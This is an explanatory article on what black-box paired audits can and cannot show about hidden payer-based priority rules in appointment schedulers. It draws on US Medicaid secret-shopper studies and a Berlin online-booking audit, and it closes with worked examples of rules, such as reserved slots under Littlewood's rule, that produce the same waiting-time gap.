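# What black-box outcome audits can infer about a hidden scheduling priority rule

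## Schedulers, priority rules and paired tests

An appointment scheduler is software that assigns appointment requests to open times in a calendar, called slots. Clinics, hospitals and booking sites use schedulers, which usually give the patient a date. The priority rule determines which slot is offered, based on the request's attributes and the state of the calendar. Patients and regulators can seldom read this rule.

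In a black-box audit, the auditor tries to learn about the rule from requests and answers alone, without seeing the code, model, settings or logs. Each test request is called a probe. The auditor commonly sends two probes that differ in one respect, such as the payer (the public programme, statutory fund or private insurer that pays for the visit), and compares the appointment dates offered. Researchers used this method on human receptionists before software took over part of the receptionists' job, and much of the evidence on medical appointments still comes from telephone calls.

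### What a scheduler takes in and returns

A scheduler works from four inputs. The request gives the reason for the visit, the doctor or clinic wanted and the payer. The patient record may add a referral, a diagnosis or a history of missed visits. The calendar contains the open slots, including any reserved slots, which only patients with certain payers may book. The fourth input is the competing requests of other patients. An auditor writes the request and can, within limits, choose the record, for instance by posing as a new patient. The auditor cannot control the calendar or the competing requests.

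A scheduler may refuse a request, ask for more information or put the person on a waiting list instead of offering a date, so an auditor has to record these outcomes as well as the dates. In TechTarget's *Are AI agents the key to optimizing online appointment scheduling?*, Maggie Gentry of the health system Community Health Network calls medical booking "a gated process", in which a patient who needs a referral cannot book a slot without one. Barber, Moorhead and colleagues (2026) found in *Weighed Down by Paperwork* that 27 of 35 centres for weight-loss surgery in North and South Carolina required some step before an appointment, such as an online application, a seminar or a referral.

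Schedulers also differ in when they respond to requests. Under immediate offer, the system shows open slots at once, as most booking sites do. Under pooled requests, the system collects requests and assigns slots to them together, as a waiting list does. Suppose a clinic has open slots on days 3, 10 and 24, and three patients ask for the earliest date on the same morning: Ana at 9:00, Ben at 9:05 and Cleo at 9:10. Ben's case is urgent. If the clinic immediately offers each patient the earliest open slot, Ana gets day 3, Ben day 10 and Cleo day 24, and Ben's request can't affect Ana's date. If the clinic pools the morning's requests and sorts them by urgency, Ben gets day 3 and Ana day 10. Ana's date now depends on Ben's request, which an auditor in her place would not know about.

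A request with attributes *x*, made when the calendar is in state *c*, receives the immediate offer *s* = *f*(*x*, *c*). Earlier patients affect the offer only through the slots they have left open, which *c* already includes. For *n* pooled requests, the assignment is (*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) = *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *c*), and an auditor who sends request 1 sees only *x*₁ and *s*₁. Pooling can last a long time. *Caregiver Perceptions of the Potential Utility of a Specialized Family Peer Program*, an interview study, describes families who spent more than three months on waiting lists, often at several clinics at once. An auditor whose probe joined such a list would wait as long for an answer.

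### Three meanings of "the rule"

A clinic's rule can mean the input-output function, the software that computes it, or the purpose for which somebody chose it. Suppose a clinic offers no appointments before day 15 to patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. That describes part of the function. The software could be a line of code that checks the payer, a calendar in which staff have labelled the early slots for private patients, or a statistical model with no explicit instruction about Medicaid. The managers may have chosen this function because they wanted higher fees, were keeping to a contract, or were reacting to missed visits.

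"Priority rule" here means the function. Dates are direct evidence about the function, but inferring the software or the purpose from them requires further assumptions. Even people who work inside the system can be unsure of the purpose. In *Frontline perspectives on barriers to care for patients with California Medicaid*, interviewees reported difficulty finding slots for patients with managed Medi-Cal, California's version of Medicaid. They did not know whether the restrictions were official health system policy, the preference of individual providers or limits from Medi-Cal itself. Some suspected that low payment was the cause.

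### The secret-shopper method

In a secret-shopper audit, trained callers pose as patients, follow a script and record what the office offers. *Primary Care Access for New Patients* (Rhodes, Kenney and colleagues, 2014) reports 12,907 such calls to 7,788 primary care practices in ten US states. Ten callers made the calls between November 2012 and April 2013, before the large insurance expansions of 2014. In each script, the caller had private insurance, Medicaid or no insurance. The caller asked for the earliest appointment with a particular doctor, agreed to see someone else in the office if that was sooner or the doctor was unavailable, and named an insurance plan only when asked. Callers cancelled every appointment before hanging up or right after.

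Appointments went to 84.7% of privately insured callers, compared with 57.9% of Medicaid callers. Uninsured callers who could pay the full price at the visit got an appointment 78.8% of the time, but only 15.4% found one that required $75 or less on the day. Half of the scripts mentioned a very high blood pressure reading, which made no difference to the chance of getting an appointment.

The Medicaid figure, if anything, overstates access, because the team placed Medicaid calls only to offices with a Medicaid contract, which excluded 35.4% of the eligible offices. Repeat calls also raised the private rate. When an office did not take the largest private plan in the county, the caller rang again with the next largest. With the largest plan alone, 77.5% of private calls led to an appointment, still well above the Medicaid rate.

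Nearly all of the difference between private and Medicaid callers was in whether an office offered them an appointment. Among callers who got one, the median wait in most states was between 5 and 8 days for both payers. Massachusetts was the exception, with 13 days for private callers and 15 for Medicaid callers. An auditor who compared only appointment dates would have missed the main result. Offices told 69.1% of refused Medicaid callers that their insurance was the reason, and told 90.5% of refused private callers that the office was taking no new patients. These explanations are evidence of purpose, but they are only as reliable as the receptionist's knowledge and candour.

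These numbers are now out of date. In *Primary Care Appointment Availability and the ACA Insurance Expansions*, Candon, Polsky and colleagues found that availability for Medicaid callers in the ten-state audit rose by 5.4 percentage points between 2012 and 2016, while availability for private callers stayed stable. In *Disparities in Primary Care Wait Times in Medicaid versus Commercial Insurance*, Gotlieb, Rhodes and Candon found that waits for simulated Medicaid patients grew over the same period. So appointment availability can improve while wait times worsen.

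*Medicaid Patients Have Greater Difficulty Scheduling Health Care Appointments* (Hsiang, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 34 audits. Medicaid callers had a 1.6-fold lower likelihood of getting a primary care appointment than privately insured callers, and a 3.3-fold lower likelihood of getting a specialist appointment. If 80 of every 100 privately insured callers got an appointment, 50 of every 100 Medicaid callers would get one in primary care and about 24 would in specialty care. The ratio in the ten-state audit was about 1.5 (84.7 to 57.9).

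An average over many offices is weak evidence about the rule in any one of them. Suppose every office accepts all private callers. A 1.6-fold difference in acceptance rates would arise if three in eight offices refused all Medicaid callers and the rest accepted them all, or if every office refused three in eight Medicaid callers.

### The paired test

In a paired test, the auditor sends two probes that differ in only one attribute to the same scheduler at nearly the same time. The auditor needs both answers from the same scheduler to learn about that scheduler. The gap is the difference in days between the slots offered to the two probes. Rhodes and colleagues did not run paired tests in this sense. They sampled offices separately for each type of insurance, and although many offices got more than one call, the purpose was "not to compare acceptance within the same office".

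The timing matters because the calendar keeps changing. Write *w*(M, *c*) for the wait that a Medicaid probe gets when the calendar is in state *c*, and *w*(P, *c*) for the wait of a matching private probe. If the private call comes first, at *c*₁, and the Medicaid call later, at *c*₂, the auditor observes

*w*(M, *c*₂) − *w*(P, *c*₁) = [*w*(M, *c*₂) − *w*(P, *c*₂)] + [*w*(P, *c*₂) − *w*(P, *c*₁)].

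The first bracketed term is the gap the auditor wants to measure. The second reflects changes to the calendar between the two tests, which have nothing to do with the payer.

Barber and colleagues called each surgery centre twice, once as a Medicaid patient and once as a private patient, with at least two weeks between the calls. They randomized the order of the calls so that changes in the centres' calendars should cancel out on average. They reached 24 centres, found a median wait of 20 days and saw no difference by insurance. But at any one centre, two weeks of bookings and cancellations could easily hide a real gap of several days or create a false one, and 24 centres is a small sample for averaging out such changes. Calling twice within the hour would leave less time for the calendar to change, but the second caller cannot get the earliest slot if the first still holds it, so prompt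 cancellation matters even more in a paired test than in an ordinary survey.

### Who runs these audits now

University researchers still run many of these tests, sometimes with help from commercial firms. *A qualitative mystery shopper study* is part of a larger project in which a national research firm helped test 736 primary care offices around Los Angeles, Houston and New York in spring 2024.

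US states will soon have to commission audits of their own. The federal regulation on Medicaid managed care, in which a state pays health plans to deliver Medicaid services, requires annual secret-shopper surveys by a body independent of both the state Medicaid agency and the plans. Under eCFR's *Network adequacy standards* as of June 2026, patients must be able to get a routine outpatient mental health appointment within 10 business days, and a primary care or obstetric and gynaecological one within 15. A plan complies if the surveys show that appointments are available within these limits at least 90% of the time.

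In 2026 this duty was law but did not yet apply. The surveys become compulsory with the first contract rating period that begins on or after 9 July 2028. Mercer's *CMS Medicaid Managed Care Final Rule*, a consultancy's timeline, gives a start between January and July 2029, depending on the state. Many states already use such surveys, according to the National Health Law Program's *Best Practices for Medicaid Secret Shopper Survey Implementation*. Aurrera Health Group's *CMS Managed Care Rule Implementation* counts 21. In November 2026 the federal Medicaid agency proposed to cut a range of other requirements. Legal 500's *Cutting Red Tape And Tightening Eligibility* (2026) does not mention the surveys in its summary of that proposal. This is weak evidence that the proposal leaves them in place, because a summary can omit things.

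The federal surveys measure a Medicaid caller's wait against a fixed limit, and the regulation does not require a privately insured caller for comparison, so they are not paired tests. A plan could pass even if its clinics saw private patients much sooner, or fail because its clinics made everyone wait equally long. HCPLive's *Medicaid Enrollees Struggle to Receive Psychiatric Care* describes an audit in four large cities with the same limitation. Medicaid callers obtained only 87 appointments from 320 clinicians, but without commercially insured callers, the investigators could not attribute the shortage to the payer.

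Automation has changed the receptionist's job more than it has eliminated it. In *Assessment of Gynecologic Emergency Triage and Appointment Wait Times*, 988 of 1,114 calls to physicians' offices reached a front-desk representative. TechTarget cites a 2022 survey in which about 70% of patients said they still had to call the office after trying to book online. It also describes a modest use of AI in booking. Community Health Network piloted agents that step in when a visitor to its urgent care site gives up, ask about distance and preferred times, and suggest options.

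Receptionists who take calls often rely on scheduling software. In 11.7% of their calls in 2012 and 2013, Rhodes and colleagues could not establish whether an appointment was available, in many of them because the practice's electronic system required an insurance number first. A telephone audit may therefore test the receptionist and the software together, while an audit of a booking site, such as the one of a Berlin platform, does not involve a receptionist.

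### Identifiability

Even an auditor with unlimited probes may not be able to answer some questions about a rule. For example, a clinic's only payers might be Medicaid, which pays it $60 a visit, and a private insurer, which pays $120. Slots are open on days 3 and 15. Under Rule A, Medicaid patients may book only from day 15 on. Under Rule B, the same restriction applies to any patient whose payer pays less than $80.

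| Payer | Fee | Rule A offers | Rule B offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | $60 | day 15 | day 15 |
| Private insurer | $120 | day 3 | day 3 |
| Second private insurer, if the clinic took one | $70 | day 3 | day 15 |

As long as the clinic deals with only the two payers in the upper rows, every probe gets the same answer under rules A and B, so no number of probes can distinguish them.

Two rules are observationally equivalent if they give the same answers to every probe the auditor can send. A feature of a rule is identifiable if all observationally equivalent rules share it. In the example, the auditor can identify that Medicaid patients get nothing before day 15, because this is true under both A and B. The auditor cannot identify whether the scheduler responds to the payer's name or to the fee.

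More calls would have reduced the sampling error in the Medicaid rate of Rhodes and colleagues, which had a 95% confidence interval of 54.8% to 61.0%. But more calls of the same kind would not help choose between rules A and B. Once the clinic accepts the insurer that pays $70, a single request in that insurer's name would distinguish the rules, because it gets day 3 under one and day 15 under the other.

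What an auditor can identify therefore depends on which probes are possible, and practical or ethical limits can rule some out. Barber and colleagues, for instance, told their callers not to give false insurance numbers, so the callers could not learn about dates that an office would release only to someone with a number. If two programs return the same slot for every request and every state of the calendar, no outside test can tell which one a clinic runs, even if their code is entirely different.

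## What a gap in waiting time establishes

About 11% of people in Germany have private health insurance, which generally pays doctors more than the statutory insurance that most others have. In *How Online Scheduling Platforms Affect Insurance-Based Disparities in Access*, Kreuzenbeck and Angerer (2026) tested whether the kind of insurance changes the dates that patients see on Doctolib, a commercial booking platform to which doctors pay a monthly fee. They sent paired probes to Berlin specialists' booking pages, which work by immediate offer.

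### The Berlin audit

Between 6 January and 26 February 2025, the auditors screened 1,867 listings. They used two profiles that were new to the platform, a 42-year-old man with statutory insurance and a 36-year-old woman with private insurance. For each specialty, they searched under both profiles on the same day, in the same browser session where possible. At each listing they chose a first consultation for a new patient, or a general appointment if the practice did not offer one. They followed the booking steps, noted the earliest date and stopped before the final confirmation, so they never took an appointment.

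The audit found slots for both profiles at 492 listings, which the paper calls practices, although one practice may have several listings. The average wait was 50.4 days for the statutory profile and 22.6 days for the private profile, a gap of 27.8 days (95% confidence interval 23.6 to 31.9). The median waits were 37 and 7 days.

| Specialty | Practices | Private earlier | Same date | Statutory earlier | Mean gap (days) |
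|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedics | 159 | 121 | 29 | 9 | 25.0 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 103 | 46 | 41 | 16 | 20.1 |
| Ear, nose and throat | 75 | 45 | 27 | 3 | 30.7 |
| Cardiology | 14 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 130.7 |
| Paediatrics | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| All twelve specialties | 492 | 283 | 172 | 37 | 27.8 |

The cardiology figure depends on a few very long waits. When the auditors removed the longest 5% of waits, only 5 of the 14 cardiology practices remained, and their mean gap was 24.8 days. The overall gap fell much less, to 23.1 days.

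### What the dates support

The audit supports the limited causal claim that, at many Berlin practices, changing the insurance selection changes the slots that Doctolib shows. The two profiles got different dates at 320 of the 492 practices, and the private profile got the earlier date at 283 of those 320. Bookings and cancellations between the two searches could explain some of these differences. But if insurance made no difference, and changes in the calendar were equally likely to favour either profile, the private profile would have had the earlier date at only about 160 practices, with a standard deviation of 9.

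The confidence interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because several listings from one practice may share a calendar or a manager. The main result would change little even if the 492 pairs contained only as much information as 123 independent ones, since the interval would then run from about 19 to 36 days.

The dates are much weaker evidence about why the gap exists. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer suggest that higher fees give practices a reason to favour private patients. They point out that 96 practices showed additional self-pay or privately billed services only to the statutory profile. This fits a financial motive, but it is weak evidence that fees determined the dates, since private patients may not have needed a self-pay option. They also list more complex cases, longer consultations and different patterns of demand as possible explanations, and say they cannot distinguish between these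 with their design. Several different priority rules could produce the same gap, and a practice may also infer things about a patient from the insurance label.

The same limit applies to their conclusion that the inequality comes from Germany's dual insurance system and not from the platform. To separate the two explanations, an auditor would need the appointment dates that the same practices offer by telephone. Most of the earlier telephone audits that Kreuzenbeck and Angerer cite found smaller gaps. Breitenbach and Heinrich reported 15 days in major German cities, and Muschol and Gissel reported 9 days in Bavaria in 2019 and 6 in 2020. But these audits covered other places and years, so the larger gap in Berlin could reflect the kind of practice that joins Doctolib. In *Online Scheduling and the Digital Front Door to Unequal Care*, a commentary on the audit, Joo, Wu and Liao (2026) propose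 measuring the gap before and after practices adopt online booking, ideally alongside comparable practices that do not adopt it.

### Sex, age and the swap check

The two profiles differed in sex and age as well as insurance, so a practice that responded to sex or age would produce a gap that looked like an effect of insurance. Let *I* be the number of days that statutory insurance adds to the wait at a practice, and *D* the number added by being the 42-year-old man instead of the 36-year-old woman. If these effects add up, the original pair of probes measures *I* + *D*.

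After finishing each specialty, the auditors swapped the insurance between the profiles and checked the first 20 listings again. The gap between the swapped profiles is *I* − *D*. Half the sum of the original and swapped gaps is *I*, and half their difference is *D*. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer report that the dates followed the insurance without exception, so *D* was zero at these listings.

The check covered at most 240 listings in the twelve specialties, or 13% of those screened. These were not a random sample, because listings near the top of a private search tended to have early private dates. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer accept that the check does not fully rule out an effect of sex or age. But such an effect could explain the overall gap only if it were absent at the top of every specialty's list and large further down, which is hard to believe. Sex would be most likely to matter in gynaecology,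 since the statutory profile was a man. Yet the gap there was smaller than average, and excluding the 103 gynaecological practices would raise the overall mean gap to about 29.8 days.

In the swap check, when the man had private insurance, he got the same date that the woman had got earlier with private insurance. This suggests that few if any of the earliest slots at these listings changed between the readings, so bookings by other patients are a poor explanation for the gaps.

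### Comparing practices by their gap

Kreuzenbeck and Angerer also compared the practices that offered the private profile an earlier date with those that offered both profiles the same date. They left out the 37 practices that offered the statutory profile an earlier date.

| Group | Practices | Mean statutory wait (days) | Mean private wait (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private date earlier | 283 | 61.9 | 12.1 |
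| Same date | 172 | 37.6 | 37.6 |

They conclude that practices with faster private slots shortened the waits of private patients and correspondingly lengthened those of statutory patients. If this were right, the private patients' gain would be the statutory patients' loss. But part of the pattern follows from the way the groups were formed. Let *S* and *P* be the mean statutory and private waits in the first group, and *w* the mean wait in the second group, which is the same for both payers by definition. Then

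(*S* − *w*) + (*w* − *P*) = *S* − *P*.

In the Berlin numbers, the two differences between the groups are 24.3 and 25.5, and the first group's mean gap is 49.8. The differences must add up to that gap, so at least one of them has to be positive whatever the practices did.

Arithmetically, the 49.8 days could divide between the two differences in any proportion, and an even split can arise without any displacement of statutory patients. Suppose that the earliest private and statutory waits at each practice are drawn independently, each equally likely to be 10, 30 or 50 days. Of the nine equally likely combinations, three have an earlier private date (10 and 30, 10 and 50, and 30 and 50). Their mean private wait is 16.7 days and their mean statutory wait is 43.3. In the three combinations with equal dates, both means are 30. Practices with an earlier private date therefore have private waits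 that are 13.3 days shorter and statutory waits that are 13.3 days longer than practices with equal dates, although no practice gave a statutory patient's slot to a private patient. This example doesn't explain the Berlin gap, because it would produce as many practices with an earlier statutory date as with an earlier private one.

The groups also differ in their mix of specialties. Orthopaedic practices make up 43% of the first group and 17% of the second, and the mean private wait in orthopaedics was only 11.2 days. Some of the gap between the groups therefore reflects the difference between orthopaedics and other fields. Comparing statutory waits at the same practice before and after it started to reserve slots for private patients would give better evidence of displacement.

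### The search ranking

The audit also tested whether Doctolib places practices lower in its search results if they offer both profiles the same date. The auditors reconstructed the ranking in gynaecology, dermatology, urology, and ear, nose and throat medicine by searching under the private profile. Among 175 practices with slots for both profiles, those with equal dates ranked on average 58 places below those with an earlier private date, or almost three pages at 20 listings a page.

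The article also reports a Spearman rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree and equals 1 when they are identical. The correlation between a practice's position and its private wait is 0.702 in the body of the article, for 493 practices, but 0.574 in the abstract, and the article does not explain the difference. The abstract also gives the comparison group a mean statutory wait of 37.5 days and a mean private wait of 38.2, which is impossible if every practice in that group offered both profiles the same date. The figures in the body are better documented, and both correlations are positive, but the exact correlation is uncertain.

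A neutral ranking could produce this pattern. Suppose Doctolib sorts practices by the earliest date available to the patient who is searching. Practice A's earliest slot is on day 2 for private patients and day 40 for statutory patients. Practice B's is on day 10 for both groups, and practice C's is on day 20 for both. A private patient sees the order A, B, C, while a statutory patient sees B, C, A. A comes first in the private search because of its early slot, and the sorting rule uses no information about how A treats statutory patients.

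An auditor could test this by also reconstructing the statutory ranking. If practices with equal dates for both payers rose in the statutory search, as B and C do in the example, that would support a simple earliest-first rule. The auditor could also compare practices in one specialty that have the same private date. If those with equal dates for both payers still ranked lower, the private date alone could not explain their position.

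Combining specialties can lower the correlation between rank and waiting time even if Doctolib sorts each specialty perfectly by date, because the tenth result in gynaecology may have a different wait from the tenth in urology. A correlation below 1 therefore doesn't show that other factors affect the ranking.

Kreuzenbeck and Angerer worry that practices with short private waits become more visible, attract more patients and so have a further reason to favour private patients. They do not claim that the platform set out to favour private patients. Their concern is plausible, but the audit cannot test whether practices change in this way over time. It recorded each practice on a single occasion, either once or, for the swap check, twice.

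### What the mean gap leaves out

The mean gap of 27.8 days covers only practices that had slots for both profiles. The private profile found appointments at more than twice as many practices as the statutory profile did. Joo and colleagues distinguish the extensive margin, which is whether a patient can get any appointment, from the intensive margin, which is how long a patient waits for one. The mean gap measures only the intensive margin. In the ten-state US audit by Rhodes and colleagues, nearly all of the difference between payers was on the extensive margin.

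Leaving out practices with no statutory slots can make worse access look like an improvement. Suppose a practice offers private patients an appointment on day 5 and statutory patients one on day 205. Its 200-day gap raises the average gap. If the practice then stops offering statutory slots online, it drops out of the sample and the average falls, even though statutory patients can no longer book there online. The neurology sample may have lost many practices this way. Of the 405 neurologists registered in Berlin to treat statutory patients, only 2 offered them appointments on the platform.

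Even where both payers have slots, the first available date reveals little about how many there are. Joo and colleagues imagine two listings that each offer a private appointment in 10 days and a statutory one in 40, a gap of 30 days. One listing has a single slot for each payer, while the other has many more private slots between those dates.

*Evaluating the network adequacy of vision care services for children in Arizona* gives a real example of equal waits with unequal choice. Callers with commercial insurance and callers with the state's Medicaid programme had the same median wait, 7 days. But 19.5% of practices told the commercial caller that they had openings all day, compared with 4.2% for the Medicaid caller. These figures reflect what receptionists told callers, not a count of slots. On a booking site, an auditor could count every slot visible to each profile over the next two months,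 but would miss any that the practice hides.

Two groups of patients can also wait equally long but have to travel different distances. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer discuss *Scheduling primary care appointments online* by Kurtzman and colleagues (2018), a US audit of online booking in primary care that covered more than 4,000 listings. In their introduction, they describe its result as systematic discrimination against Medicaid patients and differences in availability. In their discussion, they say that what must be the same audit found no difference in the timing of appointments, but that Medicaid patients had to go to doctors farther away. They mistakenly cite a different study there, by Atherton and colleagues, of how patients use online booking. The two descriptions are compatible if "availability" includes distance, but neither gives the size of any difference, so they don't show that US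 platforms offer Medicaid patients later dates.

### From the average to a single practice

The 27.8-day average combines practices with very different gaps. At the 283 practices that offered the private profile an earlier date, the mean gap was 49.8 days, and at 172 there was no gap. The published averages imply that the other 37 offered the statutory profile a date about 11 days earlier than the private one, on average. Like the averages from the telephone audits, the 27.8-day figure does not describe any single practice's priority rule.

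The 37 reversals can be used to estimate how many of the 283 gaps were accidents of timing. Some practices may treat both payers alike. If bookings or cancellations between the two searches are equally likely to favour either profile, about as many of these practices would show an earlier private date as an earlier statutory date. At most 37 practices showed an earlier statutory date by accident, so the expected number of accidental gaps is at most about 37 of the 283, or 13%. The remaining 246 or so would be real differences. But the calculation is not enough to identify which practices they are, so publishing all 283 names as practices that favour private patients could mean accusing dozens of them wrongly.

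To reach a conclusion about one practice, an auditor needs more evidence from that practice. Under immediate offer, a single calendar state in which *f*(statutory, *c*) differs from *f*(private, *c*) disproves the claim that the scheduler ignores the payer, provided that the probes are otherwise alike. An auditor can check whether *c* changed between probes by sending three in quick succession, first private, then statutory, then private again. If both private probes get day 4 and the statutory probe gets day 30, other patients' bookings are an unlikely explanation, because the slot on day 4 would have had to be booked and then freed between the private probes.

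Three such probes establish a difference at one moment. A week later, once the slot on day 4 has gone, the practice might show everyone the same date. The auditor has to repeat the test on different days to estimate the practice's usual gap.

### How many pairs an audit needs

The number of pairs depends on the size of the gap and on how much gaps vary. If gaps have a standard deviation σ, the number of pairs needed to detect a mean gap of δ days is approximately

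*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the given size if it exists. In Berlin, σ was 47.2 days, so detecting a mean gap of 27.8 days requires about 23 pairs, and detecting a gap of 5 days requires about 700. With 492 pairs, the Berlin audit had 80% power to detect a mean gap of about 6 days.

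An audit needs fewer practices and fewer probes if it sends both payers' probes to the same practices, because practices with long waits for one payer tend to have long waits for the other. Given the Berlin standard deviations of 52.2 days for statutory waits and 36.8 days for private waits, an auditor who used separate practices for each payer would need about 1,280 practices per payer, or 2,560 in total, to detect a 5-day difference. The paired design needs 700 practices and 1,400 probes.

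The formula is only rough for small samples of such uneven data. Over a third of the Berlin gaps were zero, while a few were very large, so including one or two extreme practices could change the result from 23 pairs. Excluding the longest 5% of waits reduces the standard deviation to 33.1 days and the number of pairs needed for a 5-day gap to about 340. But the auditor would then be estimating the mean gap only among practices without very long waits.

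A non-significant result in a small specialty is weak evidence of equal treatment. The 18 dermatology practices had a mean gap of 15.6 days, with a confidence interval from −0.1 to 31.3. Given how much their gaps varied, an audit of that size had 80% power to detect only gaps of about 21 days or more. In paediatrics, all twelve practices gave both profiles the same date. But if they were a random sample from a larger group, that result would still be consistent, at the 95% level, with up to 22% of the group treating the payers differently.

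All these numbers refer to the mean across practices. For a single practice, σ would be the standard deviation of the gaps an auditor finds by repeating the test there on different days. The Berlin audit did not measure this. If it were 10 days, the formula would give about 8 pairs to detect a usual gap of 10 days. The auditor would actually need about 10 pairs, because a standard deviation estimated from so few is uncertain.

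### When two probes compete for one slot

The two probes of a pair can affect each other. Suppose a clinic ignores the payer and has open slots on days 3 and 10. If the private probe books first and takes day 3, the statutory probe gets day 10, and the auditor records a gap of 7 days that the audit itself caused. If the statutory probe books first, the gap is −7 days.

If the auditor randomizes the order within each pair, as Barber and colleagues did with their calls to surgery centres, these errors cancel on average over many such clinics, though not within any one pair. Random order can still leave a bias when the payers have access to different later slots. Suppose a clinic has one slot on day 3 and one on day 20 that either probe can book, and one on day 4 reserved for private patients. The earliest date is day 3 for both, so the true gap is zero. If the private probe books first, it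 takes day 3 and the statutory probe gets day 20, a gap of 17 days. If the statutory probe books first, it takes day 3 and the private probe gets day 4, a gap of −1. The average over both orders is 8 days, which is evidence that private patients have more slots but is wrong as an estimate of the gap in earliest dates.

Leaving the booking unfinished avoids the problem, because the first probe leaves the slot open for the second. The Berlin auditors used this method. It works only if the site does not hold a slot while a user fills in the form. If it does, the auditor has to wait until the hold expires, which gives other patients more time to change the calendar.

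Randomizing the order of searches is useful even when the audit doesn't complete the bookings. If the private search always came first, and other patients booked more early slots than they cancelled between the two searches, the statutory dates would be slightly too late. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer do not report randomizing the order of their searches. The stable dates in the swap check suggest that any error from search order was small, at least near the top of the lists.

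An auditor who stops before completing the booking also never learns whether it would have gone through. A site might ask for a referral or an insurance number on the last page and turn away a patient who can't provide it. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer therefore interpret the gaps they measured as differences in the opportunity to book, which may not match differences in when patients receive care.

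## Five rules that give the same gap

An auditor who repeats a paired test at one clinic may become sure that the payer changes the appointment date and still not know the priority rule. The clinic below is hypothetical, but two of its possible rules draw on research, one on selling airline seats and the other on predicting missed visits.

### One night at the clinic

A specialist holds a session every two weeks, with six slots for new patients. The next two sessions are on day 10 and day 24. Two of the day 10 slots are already booked, which leaves an early block of four, and all six slots on day 24 are open. The clinic pools each day's requests, a nurse rates their urgency from 0 to 10, and the scheduler assigns slots overnight.

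One morning, an auditor sends two probes with urgency 6, one with private insurance and one with Medicaid. Four private patients send requests later that day. The next morning, the private probe gets day 10 and the Medicaid probe gets day 24, a gap of 14 days. Any of these rules would produce that result:

- (a) Strict payer priority. The scheduler places every private request before any Medicaid request, and goes by urgency within each group.
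- (b) Reserved slots. The software reserves four of the six slots in each session for private patients and leaves two general slots for anyone. It takes requests in order of arrival.
- (c) An urgency score. The scheduler adds 3 to the urgency of private requests. Scores of 8 or more get the early block, highest first, and the earlier request wins a tie. Everyone else starts at day 24.
- (d) A no-show prediction. A model estimates each patient's risk of missing the visit from the payer and the attendance record. Patients with a risk of 20% or more start at day 24, and the rest get the earliest open slot in order of arrival.
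- (e) Separate calendars. The practice has put four slots of each session in a private calendar and two in a general one. The scheduler takes requests in order of arrival and offers the first open slot in any calendar that the patient may use.

| Request, in order of arrival | Urgency | Score in (c) | Risk in (d) | Offer under all five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private probe | 6 | 9 | 12% | day 10 |
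| Medicaid probe | 6 | 6 | 24% | day 24 |
| First private patient | 9 | 12 | 12% | day 10 |
| Second private patient | 7 | 10 | 12% | day 10 |
| Third private patient | 5 | 8 | 12% | day 10 |
| Fourth private patient | 3 | 6 | 12% | day 24 |

Under strict priority, five private requests compete for four early slots. The scheduler gives the slots to the requests with urgency 9, 7, 6 and 5. The private request with urgency 3 gets day 24, and so does the Medicaid probe, which comes last.

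Under the urgency score, the private probe has 6 + 3 = 9 points and the Medicaid probe has 6. Four requests reach 8 points, exactly enough to fill the early block. Under the no-show model, the Medicaid probe has a risk of 24%, which is above the limit, so it starts at day 24. The five private requests each have a risk of 12%, and the first four to arrive get day 10.

Reserved slots and separate calendars produce the same dates because the two general slots on day 10 are already taken. The Medicaid probe gets a general slot on day 24, while the first four private requests get the private slots on day 10.

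Even an auditor who saw all six dates could not tell which rule the clinic used. Under every rule, the Medicaid probe would still get day 24 without the private probe, so the private probe did not create the gap by taking a slot the Medicaid probe would otherwise have received.

### Reserving slots for higher fees

A clinic could arrive at the four reserved slots in rule (b) just by trying to maximize its income. Revenue management deals with selling a fixed capacity to customers who pay different prices. The textbook chapter *Single Resource Revenue Management with Independent Demands* describes the basic case, in which a seller must decide how much capacity to offer at the low fare before seeing the demand at the high fare. Kenneth Littlewood of the airline BOAC published a solution in 1972.

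Suppose Medicaid pays the clinic *r*ₗ for a visit and private insurers pay a higher rate, *r*ₕ. Medicaid patients ask for slots in a session first, and private patients ask later. Let *D* be the number of private patients who will ask. The clinic decides whether to protect one slot for them, then a second, and so on.

If the clinic gives the *y*-th slot to a Medicaid patient, it earns *r*ₗ for certain. If it holds the slot, it earns *r*ₕ only if at least *y* private patients ask. The expected income from holding the slot is therefore *r*ₕ × P(*D* ≥ *y*), and the clinic gains by holding it as long as

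P(*D* ≥ *y*) > *r*ₗ / *r*ₕ.

The probability falls as *y* rises, so at some point another protected slot is no longer worth its cost. If demand could take any value, not just whole numbers, the clinic would stop where

P(*D* > *y*) = *r*ₗ / *r*ₕ.

This is Littlewood's rule. The clinic protects *y* slots, where the chance that high-paying demand exceeds *y* equals the ratio of the low payment to the high one. Course slides from the University of Padua give it as *y* = *F*⁻¹(1 − *r*ₗ / *r*ₕ), where *F*(*y*) is the chance that high-paying demand is at most *y*. Since a clinic can only protect whole slots, it should choose the largest *y* that satisfies the inequality.

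Let Medicaid pay $60 and private insurers $120, so that the ratio is 0.5. Suppose the clinic's past sessions suggest these chances of private demand:

| Protected slot | Chance that private demand reaches it | Expected income if held | Income from a Medicaid patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | $120 | $60 |
| Second | 100% | $120 | $60 |
| Third | 90% | $108 | $60 |
| Fourth | 70% | $84 | $60 |
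| Fifth | 40% | $48 | $60 |
| Sixth | 15% | $18 | $60 |

Holding the fourth slot is worth $24 more than giving it to a Medicaid patient, but holding the fifth is worth $12 less, so the clinic should protect four slots and leave two open to Medicaid patients. Lecture slides from Seoul National University call four the protection level and two the booking limit. If Medicaid paid $90, the ratio would be 0.75 and the clinic would protect only three slots.

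The calculation uses only two fees and a forecast of demand, so a clinic could produce the 14-day gap without anyone intending to make Medicaid patients wait, although a manager who did intend it could choose the same number.

Littlewood's rule is only an approximation for a clinic because it assumes that low-paying customers book first. *An Airline Seat Management Model for a Single Leg Route* says this often happens with airlines, since holidaymakers tend to book before business travellers, and many airlines enforce the order by requiring advance booking for cheap fares. Medicaid patients have no obvious reason to ask for appointments earlier than private patients. The Padua slides also assume that nobody cancels or fails to appear, but patients often do both.

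### Predicting missed visits

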